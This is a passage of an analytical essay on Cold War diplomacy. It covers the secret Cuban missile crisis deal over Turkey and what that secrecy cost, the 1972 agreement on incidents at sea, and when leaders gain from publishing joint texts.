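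#### What the secret cost

Khrushchev could not show what he had obtained. He seemed to his colleagues, Fidel Castro and the Chinese to have retreated in return for only a promise about Cuba, and the Chinese mocked him for it. His handling of the crisis was one of his colleagues' complaints when they removed him in 1964.

Officials in Washington lied to keep the deal secret. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Congress in 1963 that there had been no deal over Turkey. Robert Kennedy's memoir, published after his death, hinted at one, and its editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted only in 1989 that he had toned down the passage. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that the secrecy had misled their colleagues, successors and allies into thinking that standing firm had been enough. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson was among those who did not know, though he had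 plenty of other reasons for his later refusal to compromise over Vietnam.

Secrecy also gets harder to keep as more people have to approve the result. According to a report on a Tufts University event about negotiation, the public may feel blindsided by a deal that emerges from prolonged secrecy, and ratification can then fail. Leaks, true or false, can disrupt the talks before then. Kennedy avoided these problems because nobody had to ratify the removal of 15 missiles. In writing about Donald Trump's talks with Kim Jong Un, the political scientists Katagiri and Min add that talks that begin with the leaders are less likely to stay private and more likely to turn into posturing.

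### When a public joint text adds something

Kennedy's promise could stay private because very few people had to act on it and he could carry it out within months. Soviet intelligence could also see whether the missiles were gone. The texts of the 1970s failed largely because nobody could say what would count as a breach.

At the same Moscow summit in 1972, the American navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea. It set out how warships should behave near each other and banned mock attacks. A captain could see whether the other side had broken a rule, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. They kept meeting in the early 1980s, when most other contacts had stopped.

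These cases suggest that leaders gain from publishing a joint text when:

- more than two actors have to coordinate;
- the promise has to outlast the leaders who make it;
- others can check whether the parties are keeping it.

The first condition follows from the email game, since separate assurances leave each party unsure what the others have heard. But it doesn't hold for every group. In 1962, more than two governments were involved, because Turkey had to give up the missiles, and telling Turkey about the bargain would have made that harder. The Americans offered submarines in the Mediterranean as a replacement and didn't mention the deal with Khrushchev. Publicity helps a group whose members all want the same outcome and hold back only because they are unsure of each other, but it hurts when a member would refuse if it knew the terms.

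The same crisis produced an exception to the second condition. Kennedy's offer not to invade Cuba appeared in a published letter, but it depended on inspections that Castro refused, and the two governments never turned it into a joint text. By the end of 1964 Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev was out of power, but the understanding survived because both governments still found it useful. Its terms were unclear, though. When a Soviet diplomat asked in August 1970 whether it still held, Kissinger had to search old messages to find out what Kennedy had agreed to. Nixon's government confirmed it, and within weeks the two sides were arguing about whether it allowed a Soviet submarine base in Cuba, which a joint text might have settled if it had covered submarines.

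The Geneva sentence is a hard case for the third test. Nobody can check whether a government believes that a nuclear war cannot be won, so by this test publishing the sentence should have added very little. Yet when Washington would not repeat it between 2018 and 2020, other governments noticed and some worried. They could check whether a government was still willing to state the belief, because the sentence was short and its wording hardly changed. By contrast, a government could drop one of the twelve principles of 1972 in practice and still reaffirm the whole list.
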